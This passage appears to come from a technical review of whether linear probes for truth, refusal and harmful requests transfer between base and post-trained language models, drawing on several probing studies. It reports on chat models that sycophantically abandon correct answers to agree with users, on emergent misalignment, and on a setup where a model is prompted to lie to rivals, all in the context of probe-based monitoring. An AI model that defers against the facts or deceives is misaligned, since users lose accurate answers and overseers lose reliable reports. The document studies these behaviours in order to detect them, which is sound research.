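The measure itself might explain some of the failures. A model that gives TRUE a probability of 70 per cent has a log ratio of 0.85, while one that gives it 99 per cent has a log ratio of 4.6. If base models are less confident, a patch could flip the base model's answer and still reach a much lower value than a patch in the tuned model. A difference in where the models store facts is a less likely cause, because almost the same tokens and layers matter in both.

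Laubrock's patching experiments on negated statements suggest that much of the change from post-training is in how a model uses the statement. He ran the same prompt through both versions of a model and exchanged their activations at chosen positions. In several of the models, post-training had greatly improved the answers. From the middle layers on, exchanging the activations at the positions after the statement, where the model forms its answer, transferred this improvement. In earlier layers, the statement's own activations also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he traced. Du and colleagues used different models and a different kind of exchange, but Laubrock's results are a reason not to treat every failed patch as a sign of new knowledge.

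### Testing a tuned model's probe on the base model

No published test appears to fit a truth probe on a chat model and report separately how well it works on the base model. Du and colleagues, Tsatsos, and Liu and colleagues all fit their probes on an earlier model and apply them to a further-trained version of it.

Laubrock comes closest to testing whether transfer runs backwards. At each layer, he trains a probe on either the base or the final model and tests it on the other. However, he averages the loss over the two directions, so perfect transfer forwards with poor transfer backwards could give the same average loss as moderate transfer both ways.

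Transfer could easily work better in one direction than the other. Suppose again that the tuned model has two features that separate true from false statements in the training data, while the base model has only the first. A probe fitted on the base model uses only the shared feature, while a probe fitted on the tuned model gives both features equal weight, and in the base model the second adds only noise. With the same noise as in the earlier example, where a borrowed probe beat a native one, the tuned model's probe would classify 76 per cent of the base model's statements correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the base model's own probe.

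For a different property, hallucination, Simhi and colleagues trained classifiers on Goat-7B, which they describe as a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and applied them to the base model, Llama-2-7B. The paper they cite for Goat, *The Poison of Alignment* (Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues, 2023), describes supervised fine-tuning of the Llama 2 foundation model on conversations from a chat app and a public dataset, after removing answers that withheld what the user had asked for. Moving a classifier from Goat to Llama 2 is therefore backward transfer, though across a lighter change than the full post-training of a released assistant.

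The classifiers predict, before the model answers, whether it will go wrong on a question whose answer it knows. Simhi and colleagues counted an answer as known if the model gave it in at least four of five samples. They then provoked errors in two ways:

- In one test they put a passage with an altered fact after the question, for example that a human diploid cell has 2 chromosomes. A model that answers 46 counts as hallucinating because it ignores the passage, even though 46 is correct.
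- In the other test they put three wrongly answered questions before the real one, which can lead the model to answer wrongly too.

In both tests, the classifiers trained on Goat did better than chance on Llama 2 but much worse than Llama 2's own classifiers. Classifiers trained on Llama 2 and tested on Goat gave similar results, so the loss doesn't seem specific to backward transfer. Du and colleagues' truth probes lost almost nothing in forward transfer, but this difference probably has more to do with the property being probed than with the direction of transfer.

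One reason may be that the labels depend on the model's behaviour. On the altered passages, Simhi and colleagues found 2,869 hallucinations and 1,673 answers that followed the passage for Llama 2, compared with 1,261 hallucinations and 3,019 answers that followed the passage for Goat. The models evidently respond differently to the passages, so a classifier that has learned when Goat hallucinates can fail on Llama 2 even if the activations have hardly changed. The label for a statement about a city, by contrast, is the same for every model.

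### Refusal transfers differently

Some directions are less usable after post-training than the truth direction. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model as the mean activation on 128 harmful instructions minus the mean on 128 harmless ones. They added this direction to the model's activations on 100 harmless prompts and counted how many replies began with a phrase such as "I can't".

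| Source of the refusal direction | Llama base refuses | Llama SFT refuses | Llama Instruct refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| SFT model | not reported | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct model | not reported | not reported | 100% |

Llama Instruct refuses every harmless prompt when its own direction is added, but only 8 per cent of them when the base model's direction is added. The gap is also large in Gemma-2-9B (75 against 9 per cent), but narrower in the much smaller Qwen-1.5-0.5B (68 against 27 per cent).

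The very low cosine between Llama's base and tuned refusal directions is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues picked the most effective token for each model, the fourth from last in the base model and the last in Instruct. They also used different prompt templates. Part of the low cosine may therefore come from comparing different positions in the text. The difference in position can't explain the weak steering in Gemma and Qwen, where they used the last token for both versions.

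The SFT model is an exception, because the base direction makes it refuse 85 per cent of harmless prompts. Du and colleagues suggest that it may be more inclined to refuse. Tsatsos cites Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the way a model computes refusal depends on the post-training method. That difference could also make the two tuned models respond differently.

A refusal direction depends on how the model behaves, much as the hallucination labels do. Without steering, the Llama base model refuses 21 per cent of harmful prompts and Instruct refuses 98 per cent. The base direction may therefore mostly reflect the difference in subject matter between harmful and harmless prompts, while the Instruct direction also reflects refusal. But steering with the base direction makes the base model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts, so the direction can't reflect subject matter alone.

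Refusal directions do transfer backwards, from the chat model to the base model. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. Without steering, these models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests on average, while their chat versions refused 90 per cent. Steering the base models with a refusal direction from either the base or the chat model raised their refusal rate to more than 88 per cent, and could also make them refuse harmless requests. The base models therefore already had some way of turning the chat model's direction into a refusal.

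This is the opposite of the patching results for facts, where activations from the base model worked in the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often didn't work in the base model. So we can't reliably predict from either experiment how well a chat model's truth probe would work on the base model.

The "base" models in the refusal study may also have learned from assistant-style text during pretraining. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, so their training data could have included its replies. With LLaMA 1, which did not have that exposure, Kissane and colleagues found that the chat model's direction could still induce refusals, but refusal directions transferred less well between the base and chat versions. The base model's own direction often produced what they call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't carry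 it out.

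## How can the direction rotate while the probe keeps working?

The direction that separates two classes can rotate by 30 degrees or more during post-training while a frozen probe stays about as accurate as before. A probe measures position along a single line, so many of post-training's changes to the activations don't affect its score. Even a rotation that does affect the score reduces accuracy less than the angle suggests. Tsatsos made the most careful measurements, but his probes detect harmful requests rather than false statements, so applying his results to truth probes is partly an inference.

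### Movement that leaves the score unchanged

A linear probe with weights w gives an activation x the score w·x plus a fixed offset. Changing x affects the score only if part of the change lies along w, so a change at right angles to w leaves the score the same. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so post-training can move an activation in 4,095 independent directions without changing its score.

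In the earlier two-coordinate toy model, the vector between the class centres turned by 45 degrees. The frozen probe worked as well as before because the vector also grew from length 2 to 2.83, which kept its component along w at 2. If the vector had turned without growing, that component would have shrunk to 1.41 and the classes would have moved closer together on the probe's scale. The cosine between the old and new vectors is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on length.

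Lee and Kondor extend this to a whole set of probes in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). If one stacks the probes' weights into a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 to an activation changes none of the scores. They prove that if two models have sets of probes that produce the same scores on the same inputs, their activation spaces match once one ignores the directions that each set can't detect. The activations can differ in any way along those directions. Under the theorem, each model can have its own probes, but a frozen probe keeps working only if the tuned model keeps the relevant difference along the w found in the base model.

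A second result in the same paper shows why a large angle needn't mean that information has been lost. Lee and Kondor consider two models that give identical outputs on every input and compute them by multiplying the final-layer activations by a matrix. Under mild conditions, the two models' final-layer activations differ by an invertible linear map, which the output weights undo. The map could turn a direction by any angle, even 90 degrees, without changing the model's outputs. A frozen probe would then fail although the model still had all the information. Such a drastic change is unlikely in practice because post-training starts from the base model's weights.

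### Rotation and accuracy in eight tuned models

Tsatsos measured the rotation and the frozen probe's accuracy in tuned versions of four base models. Each base model has an instruct version from its developer and a distilled version from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". He fed the prompts to every model as plain text and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens. He then rescaled each coordinate by its mean and standard deviation in the base model and fitted a logistic regression. To test the probes on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, he divided XSTest into eight groups, held out one group at a time and trained on the other seven.

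He measured the rotation of a different vector, which he calls the safety direction. It is the mean activation on unsafe prompts minus the mean activation on safe ones. Before comparing the base and tuned versions of this direction, he divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. The table gives averages over the eight held-out groups.

| Base model | Tuned version | Rotation | Base probe on base model (AUC) | Base probe on tuned model (AUC) | Own probe on tuned model (AUC) |
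|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | instruct | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruct | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruct | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
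| Qwen2.5-32B | instruct | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Applying the base model's frozen probe to a tuned model changes the probe's AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. This comparison makes the frozen probe look slightly better than it is, because the two classes are easier to separate in every tuned model. The frozen probe's AUC is lower than that of the tuned model's own probe in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. These losses are still small for rotations of up to 35 degrees.

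Tsatsos repeated the test on prompts from OR-Bench, which he never used for training. The probes had to distinguish 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 benign ones that sound harmful. Moving the probe changed its AUC by between −0.015 and +0.053. The comparison with own probes is more uneven. On Qwen2.5-14B's instruct version, the frozen probe reaches an AUC of 0.755 and the own probe 0.815, while on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's instruct version, the frozen probe reaches 0.763 and the own probe 0.735. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the XSTest angles, since the safety direction turned by 17 degrees in the 14B model and by 34 degrees in the Math model.

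There is no clear relation between angle and accuracy on XSTest either. For the five rotations above 30 degrees, four of them from distillation, accuracy changed by between −0.011 and +0.010. For the two smallest rotations, both about 17 degrees, it rose by 0.006 and 0.027.

### Is a rotation of 30 degrees unusual?

An angle means little without knowing how far other directions turn between the same two models. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way as the safety direction, but from labels unrelated to safety. For 35 of them, he split the eight prompt groups into two sets of four in every possible way, each time taking the difference between the sets' mean activations. The other three directions used labels for whether a prompt starts with "How", whether any later word has a capital letter, and whether the prompt is longer than the median.

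The control directions rotated about as far as the safety direction under distillation. The safety direction rotated slightly more than the directions from all 35 group splits in three of the four model families, and slightly less than all of them in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B family. These margins were only about 0.01 in cosine, and the direction for prompt length rotated further than the safety direction in every family. Directions estimated from a few hundred prompts contain sampling noise, so they would differ by some angle even if distillation had rotated nothing. Tsatsos estimated this noise by repeatedly splitting the prompts in half, and correcting for it changed no cosine by more than 0.03.

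Distillation therefore seems to turn many directions by roughly 30 degrees, not just the safety direction. A 30-degree angle between the truth directions of a base model and a distilled model wouldn't show that distillation had affected truth in particular unless unrelated directions had turned much less. Tsatsos reports these controls only for the distilled models, so we can't use them to judge how much rotation is normal for instruct models.

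### How far to trust these numbers

The probes come from only 450 prompts, and any two training sets share six of their seven groups, so the eight test results aren't independent. Tsatsos points out that this makes his 95 per cent intervals too narrow. Even these intervals allow for a loss of up to 0.045 on the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.034 on the distilled Llama. He claims only "similar observed accuracy", not proven equivalence.

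Averages can also hide losses on particular kinds of prompt. When he used one fixed layer per family, the frozen probe lost 0.019 AUC on the distilled Llama. (The paper's text gives 0.013 as the largest loss in this test, but its table has 0.019.) Most of that loss came from prompts about historical events, where AUC fell by 0.125, and privacy, where it fell by 0.062. Someone monitoring a model for privacy violations would care more about the privacy figure than the average.

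Tsatsos ran the instruct models on plain text, not in the chat format people use. All the base models are Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.1 models, all the distilled models come from one recipe, and the two tuned 32B models and their base ran in a compressed 4-bit form. He left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because the available ones had barely changed from their bases. His labels mark what a well-behaved model should refuse, and he ran no steering experiments, so the results concern only whether a probe can distinguish what should be refused from what shouldn't.

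### How much accuracy should a rotation cost?

The accuracy that a rotation should cost can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose a probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. Let d′ be the distance between their means, measured in units of σ. Now draw one prompt from each class and subtract the safe score from the unsafe one. The difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2, because the two variances add. AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

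AUC = Φ(d′/√2), which gives d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Next, suppose that each class's activations spread equally in every direction around their centre, and that the frozen probe's direction makes an angle θ with the line between the two centres. Projecting the activations onto the probe's direction multiplies the distance between the centres by cos θ, but the spread within each class is the same as along any other direction. The frozen probe therefore gets cos θ times the separation that the tuned model's own probe gets.

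For the distilled Llama-3.1-8B, the model's own probe has an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.09. Multiplying that by the cosine of 35.1 degrees, 0.818, shows that the frozen probe should have a d′ of about 1.71, or an AUC of 0.886. Tsatsos measured 0.897. The table shows the same calculation for other angles.

| Angle | Share of separation kept | Predicted AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.930 |
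| 17° | 0.96 | 0.921 |
| 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.886 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.852 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.770 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.601 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.500 |

We can therefore explain much of the puzzle without assuming that the rotation has any special property. Cosines fall slowly at first, and AUC changes little near its upper end, so a 17-degree rotation should lower AUC by less than 0.01. This simple model also roughly predicts that a frozen probe will still work after a 35-degree rotation.

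The frozen probes on the distilled models do somewhat better than that. Averaged over the eight groups, they kept 98, 88, 92 and 95 per cent of the separation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, where the cosines predict 82 to 86 per cent. (For Llama, the average AUCs in the earlier table give about 86 per cent. Tsatsos calculated the share for each group separately and then averaged, which gives 88.)

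This surplus is weak evidence by itself. Only the interval for Qwen2.5-Math-7B excludes zero. Treating the four families as four observations gives a p-value of 0.035, and Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory. The surplus disappears in the instruct models, where two probes are above the prediction and two are below.

### Why the share kept can differ from the cosine

Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions that don't affect the probe's output. The simple prediction assumes round clouds of activations, but real activations vary far more in some directions than others. If a cloud is long and thin, turning it can shrink both its spread and the distance between the centres along w. Since d′ is the distance divided by the spread, the two effects partly cancel.

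Let each class have spread 1 along the line between the centres and spread r at right angles to it, and turn everything together by θ. The share kept is then

cos θ / √(cos²θ + r² sin²θ).

When r = 1, the share is cos θ again. At 35.1 degrees, the probe keeps 94 per cent of the separation if the cloud is half as wide across as along (r = 0.5), all of it if the cloud has no width across (r = 0), and only 58 per cent if the cloud is twice as wide across as along (r = 2).

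The frozen probe's share of the available separation also depends on how much better the tuned model's own probe is. Suppose the centres are 2 apart along w, with spread 1, and post-training adds a difference of 1.2 along a new, independent coordinate. The line between the centres turns by 31 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.86. The frozen probe gives the new coordinate no weight, so its AUC stays at 0.921. If the new coordinate has spread 3, it adds little to the own probe's separation, and the frozen probe's share is 98 per cent. If the spread is only 0.5, the own probe improves a great deal and the frozen probe's share falls to 64 per cent, well below the cosine, even though the frozen probe works as well as it did on the base model.

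Something like this may have happened in Qwen2.5-14B's instruct version, though Tsatsos doesn't test this explanation. Its own probe gained 0.052 over the base model, the largest gain in his study. Its frozen probe's AUC also rose, but that probe fell furthest below the predicted share.

The frozen probe's share may also look larger than it should because the own probe, trained on about 400 prompts, falls short of the best possible linear classifier, especially on kinds of prompt it hasn't seen. On the OR-Bench prompts, one frozen probe beat the own probe, so the own probe wasn't the best possible classifier there.

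### Why a plain cosine misleads

The angle between two directions depends on the units of the coordinates. A few coordinates of the residual stream hold very large values, and a plain cosine mostly reflects those few. For example, the directions (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) have a cosine of 0.99, although they share nothing in the first two coordinates. If the third coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 0, 0.1) and (0, 1, 0.1), which have a cosine of about 0.01.

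Tsatsos found this instability in real models. Without rescaling, the cosine between the safety directions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled version ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which group of prompts he held out. After he divided the activations by the base model's standard deviations, the average was 0.820 ± 0.007. Unscaled cosines made the models look more alike, with a higher average than rescaled cosines in all four families (0.976 against 0.861 for Qwen2.5-32B). The high cosines that Du and colleagues report for Llama's truth directions could be inflated in the same way if they come from unscaled activations.

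Directions with very little variance cause the opposite error in comparisons of probe weights. If activations hardly vary in some direction, the weight there hardly affects any score, so fitting can leave it at an almost arbitrary value. A model has thousands of such directions. Suppose two probes both put weight 1 on the one coordinate that matters and small random weights, with standard deviation 0.02, on 8,000 coordinates that barely vary. Their scores are practically identical, but the random weights together reduce the cosine between the two probes to about 0.24.

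*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* met this problem when comparing truth probes trained on different kinds of statement in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The activations had 8,192 entries, but most of their variance lay in fewer than 100 dimensions. For most pairs of topics, the plain cosine between the probes was near zero, even for pairs such as definitions and empirical facts, where the transferred probe's AUC was 0.99. The paper instead uses the Mahalanobis cosine,

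cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. It works like a normal cosine, except that each direction counts in proportion to how much the test activations vary along it.

The weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1.73) have a plain cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Suppose the activations have variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second, with no correlation between the two. The numerator of the Mahalanobis cosine is then 1 × 1 × 1 + 0 × 1.73 × 0.01 = 1, and the denominator is √1 × √(1 + 0.01 × 1.73²), or about 1.015, so the cosine is about 0.985. The second probe has a large weight on the second coordinate, but that coordinate varies so little that the two probes score almost every example alike.

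The Mahalanobis cosine can also be much lower than the plain cosine. Probes with weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a plain cosine of 0.98. If the two coordinates have variances of 0.01 and 100, the probes' Mahalanobis cosine is −0.98, and they rank the examples in nearly opposite order.

Across pairs of datasets within the one Llama model, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset did on the other (R² = 0.98), while the plain cosine explained 56 per cent. In the same paper's simulations with five types of artificial data, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the plain one.

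This close fit is partly expected, because the Mahalanobis cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on the same kind of statement as the test data and separates true from false there almost perfectly, so its scores are a good substitute for the labels. A probe whose scores correlate strongly with those scores will also separate true from false. The measure is still useful because it shows that two probes with nearly unrelated weights can classify statements in the same way.

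The formula also accounts for the share of separation that a frozen probe keeps. If both classes in the tuned model follow normal distributions with the same within-class covariance Σ, and the tuned model's own probe is the best linear classifier, that share equals the Mahalanobis cosine, computed with Σ, between the two probes' weights. For round clouds, this is the ordinary cosine, cos θ. Tsatsos compared the weights using only ordinary cosines, which were 0.67 to 0.77 between the base probe and the distilled model's own probe. These correspond to angles of roughly 39 to 48 degrees, wider than the angles between the safety directions. He treats the cosines as lower bounds on agreement, because two regularised probes can differ even when the directions behind them agree. Nobody seems to have calculated the Mahalanobis cosine between the truth probes of a base model and its tuned version.

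### Angles that come from the prompt or the fit

Two truth probes from the same model can point in different directions if their prompts differ. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared bare sentences with prompts that ask about correctness. The two truth directions had low cosine similarity in early and middle layers, and for simple factual statements they were almost at right angles. Probes moved between the two kinds of prompt did much worse on some factual tasks, but they didn't fail everywhere. Comparing a base model on plain text with an instruct model in its chat format would therefore mix the effects of the prompt and post-training.

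Differences can also come from the fitting itself, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows. In the experiment, a system prompt gives the model a secret bit (0 or 1) to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu fitted truth probes only on conversations with allies and tested them on conversations with rivals, using 14 versions of the system prompt and the same Llama-3.1-8B weights. The AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 with a new probe for each version, and from 0.875 to 1.000 with a single frozen probe from a reference prompt.

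For one version of the prompt, the new probe and the frozen probe both scored perfectly on further conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training data can't determine which of the two a probe will track. Jayabahu doesn't compare a base model with a tuned one, but his result is a reason for caution when comparing probes fitted separately on two models, because the probes can differ greatly even if the representation of truth has not changed.

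### What an angle says about transfer

An angle is most informative when it is small and comes from properly scaled activations on identical prompts. If the classes are also roughly round and equally spread, the cosine gives a reasonable estimate of how much separation a frozen probe will keep. A large angle is a reason to test the probe, but it doesn't show that the probe has failed, let alone that the tuned model has lost the information. Even when the angle is zero, the probe may misclassify statements because its cut-off no longer fits.

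Measuring the angle also requires labelled examples and activations from the tuned model, which are enough to run the frozen probe and calculate its AUC. The angle helps explain the AUC, especially alongside control directions, but it's a poor substitute for running the probe.

The closest measurements of large rotations in truth probes come from models that were already assistants before further fine-tuning. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to play historical figures such as Darwin. Truth probes fitted before and after this training had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, which is an angle of about 14 degrees. For the Darwin model, the two probes ranked 14,400 statements almost identically (rank correlation 0.99).

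Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a version with "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. The cosine for this version was about 0.58, an angle of roughly 55 degrees, though at a later layer than in the role-playing test. The training made certain falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, score closer to true statements. This shift was at least as large on the original model's frozen probe as on a newly fitted one, which suggests that the frozen probe still responded to much the same distinction. But they use the shift to study what the model represents as true, and its size doesn't measure how accurately a frozen probe separates true from false.

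No published study appears to have repeated Tsatsos's full set of measurements for truth: rescaled angles, control directions, and AUCs for both the frozen probe and the tuned model's own probe, all on the same tuned models. Du and colleagues come closest for the step from a base model to its tuned version. They report both the cosines between truth directions and the frozen probes' accuracy.

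## Does post-training separate some kinds of falsehood from others?

Post-training may separate sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user, from other falsehoods. In Llama models of three sizes, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detect these lies less well in the chat version than in the base version. A frozen probe could therefore match Du and colleagues' results on plain facts and still miss the falsehoods people most want to catch. But the experiment did not test a probe from one model on another, and post-training could have produced the result without changing how the model represents these lies.

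### Five kinds of truth and one kind of lie

The researchers behind *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- Definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils.
- Logical, such as "99 < 100".
- Fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly".
- Ethical, meaning judgements about conduct that most people would accept, such as that it's right to tell a jury the correct information.

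Each of the first four has about 1,200 claims, half of them false. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the claims and made the false versions in several ways (adding "not", changing a number, swapping a name), so a probe can't succeed just by detecting negation. The 4,000 short ethics examples come from an existing dataset.

To make the sycophantic lies, they first recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine. They then repeated the questions, adding a message in which an invented expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, says which answer they believe. They kept the cases where the model switched to the expert's answer, and paired each with a case where the same expert endorses the model's original answer. In the paper's worked example, the model agrees with the user in both halves of the pair, so a probe has to detect that the model has changed its original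 answer.

This may not be a lie, since an unsure model might reasonably defer to a professor. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where the model was confident at first and cases where its first answer was correct, and got similar results. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switched its answer in just 8.5 per cent of cases.

In that model, probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but scored an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies.

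### Base and chat models compared

Probes trained on the factual types detect sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. A 3B Llama shows the same pattern. Probes trained on sycophantic lies also detect factual falsehoods better in the base models than in the chat models.

The effect is less robust in Qwen2.5, where it appears in the 7B and 14B versions only when the researchers raise the probe's penalty on large weights from 10⁻⁴ to 1. A change in the geometry should ideally not depend on the size of this penalty.

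The two AUCs for each model size come from different probes, one trained and tested on the base model and the other trained and tested on the chat model. The missing test is to apply the base model's factual probe, without retraining it, to the chat model's sycophantic lies. If it scored 0.74, the lies would still be about as separable along the old direction as before, as in the earlier example where a probe from another model beat one trained on the model being tested. If it scored about 0.6, the lies would have moved relative to the direction that separates plain facts. The published results fit both possibilities.

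The comparison also depends on whose answers the base models were given, which the paper doesn't specify. Its appendix describes putting each question to "the model" twice. If the base models answered the questions themselves, they probably changed their answers on different questions than the chat models did, so the two AUCs come from different test sets. If they were instead given the chat models' replies, they processed a transcript in which someone else gives a right or wrong answer, rather than abandoning an answer of their own. Telling right answers from wrong ones in a transcript is close to what a factual probe learns to do, so a higher AUC in the base models would be unsurprising.

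The format of the replies may matter too. The factual probes are trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", while a sycophantic reply reads "I believe the best answer is (D)". A probe could fail because it can't classify lettered answers, whether or not they are sycophantic. Testing it on right and wrong letters without an expert's opinion in the prompt would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the format, but the paper reports no such control.

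Whatever the cause, these results give little reason to expect a factual probe from the base model to detect sycophancy well, since it scores only 0.74 on the base model itself.

### What a general truth direction can be

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best single-dataset probe. So the chat model still has a general direction, and the factual probes' failure on sycophantic lies doesn't mean the model has lost the information.

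But a direction can separate true from false on every dataset without reflecting anything the datasets have in common. Suppose factual statements differ only in the first coordinate, with true ones centred on 2 and false ones on −2, and sycophantic replies differ only in the second, with honest ones centred on 2 and lies on −2. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A probe trained on one kind of falsehood then has an AUC of 0.998 on that kind and 0.5 on the other. The direction (1, 1) has an AUC of 0.977 on both, although the two kinds share no feature. The paper's discussion allows that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones.

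Another dataset makes it harder to say what the general direction represents. Its prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The researchers count the true statements as lies, because the user has asked for false ones. A probe trained only on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it mostly ranked true and false statements in the wrong order. The probe trained on everything does well on both this dataset and plain facts, so it can't be detecting factual truth alone. It has to score false statements as honest in this dataset and as dishonest among plain facts.

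Steering with the general direction also did slightly worse than no steering. The researchers added directions to an 8B Llama at layer 15 and gave it 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one dataset raised log P(correct) − log P(wrong) by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, these changes multiply the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively. Both effects are tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that steering changes the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

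The sycophancy direction did more harm than the general one. The researchers suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which would make it poorly suited to improving answers to factual questions. Training a probe on more varied examples before freezing it could therefore improve detection but make its direction less useful for steering.

### Does the geometry explain sycophancy?

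Earlier studies found that chat models are more sycophantic than their base models, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests that the changed geometry may explain why. One possible mechanism is that a chat model represents agreeing with a mistaken expert differently from stating a falsehood, so whatever normally keeps it from stating falsehoods may do less to stop it from agreeing.

The evidence for this is that activation geometry and sycophancy change together during post-training. The cause could run in the opposite direction, with training rewarding agreement and the activations changing because the model is now preparing a different reply. Or the chat model might be more sensitive to who is speaking, which could change both its answers and its activations. The paper also doesn't test whether the models whose geometry changed most became the most sycophantic.

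One could test the explanation by training a model to be less sycophantic and checking whether the two kinds of falsehood move back together. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ran such an experiment on two chat models, using DPO with 1,000 pairs of replies. The preferred reply corrected a user who was wrong or confirmed a user who was right. For comparison, Pandey trained other copies of the models on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled. The table gives the AUC of a probe trained on sycophancy prompts and tested on plain true and false statements.

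| Model | Sycophancy before and after DPO | AUC before | AUC after DPO | AUC after shuffled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28% → 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 52% → 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

The AUC fell slightly in both models as sycophancy fell, whereas one might expect it to rise if poor alignment between sycophancy and factual falsehood had caused the sycophancy. This is only moderate evidence against the geometric explanation. Pandey trained a small set of added weights in the attention layers, a much lighter change than making a chat model from a base model. The AUCs also come from about 200 test prompts and are uncertain by roughly 0.06 either way, so overlapping intervals don't show that they stayed within Pandey's chosen margin of 0.05.

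### The same heads can carry different directions

Pandey's main finding seems to contradict the idea that post-training separates sycophancy from other falsehoods. Across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, largely the same attention heads respond to a false statement and to a user who is wrong.

The sycophancy prompt has the form "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?", with a right or wrong answer. The factual prompt asks whether a statement containing a right or wrong answer is true or false. For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by the length of the vector difference between their average outputs on the right and wrong versions. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 for one task were also in the top 15 for the other, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the shared proportion ranged from 40 to 87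 per cent, with a median of 67.

This doesn't conflict with the results on directions, because each head writes a vector, but the ranking uses only the length of the difference. The same head could write one vector for false statements and a perpendicular one for sycophancy. For opinions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, Pandey found that many of the same heads were active, but the direction for agreement was almost perpendicular to the one for factual correctness (absolute cosine below 0.14). The directions for sycophancy and factual falsehood were closer, with an average cosine over the top 20 heads of between 0.43 and 0.81 in the six models tested (angles of 64 and 36 degrees).

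The two studies also use "sycophancy" for different labels. Pandey's probe is trained to detect whether the user is wrong, from the last token before the model answers, so its labels don't depend on how the model replies. The probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* are trained to detect whether the model has abandoned its own answer, from the tokens of the reply. A model could represent the user's error much as it represents any false statement, but represent abandoning its own answer quite differently.

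The two studies also used different kinds of questions. Pandey used trivia, which resembles the empirical facts that truth probes are usually trained on, while the other study used technical questions with lettered options. So it's not surprising that Pandey's probes did better, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUC was only 0.61.

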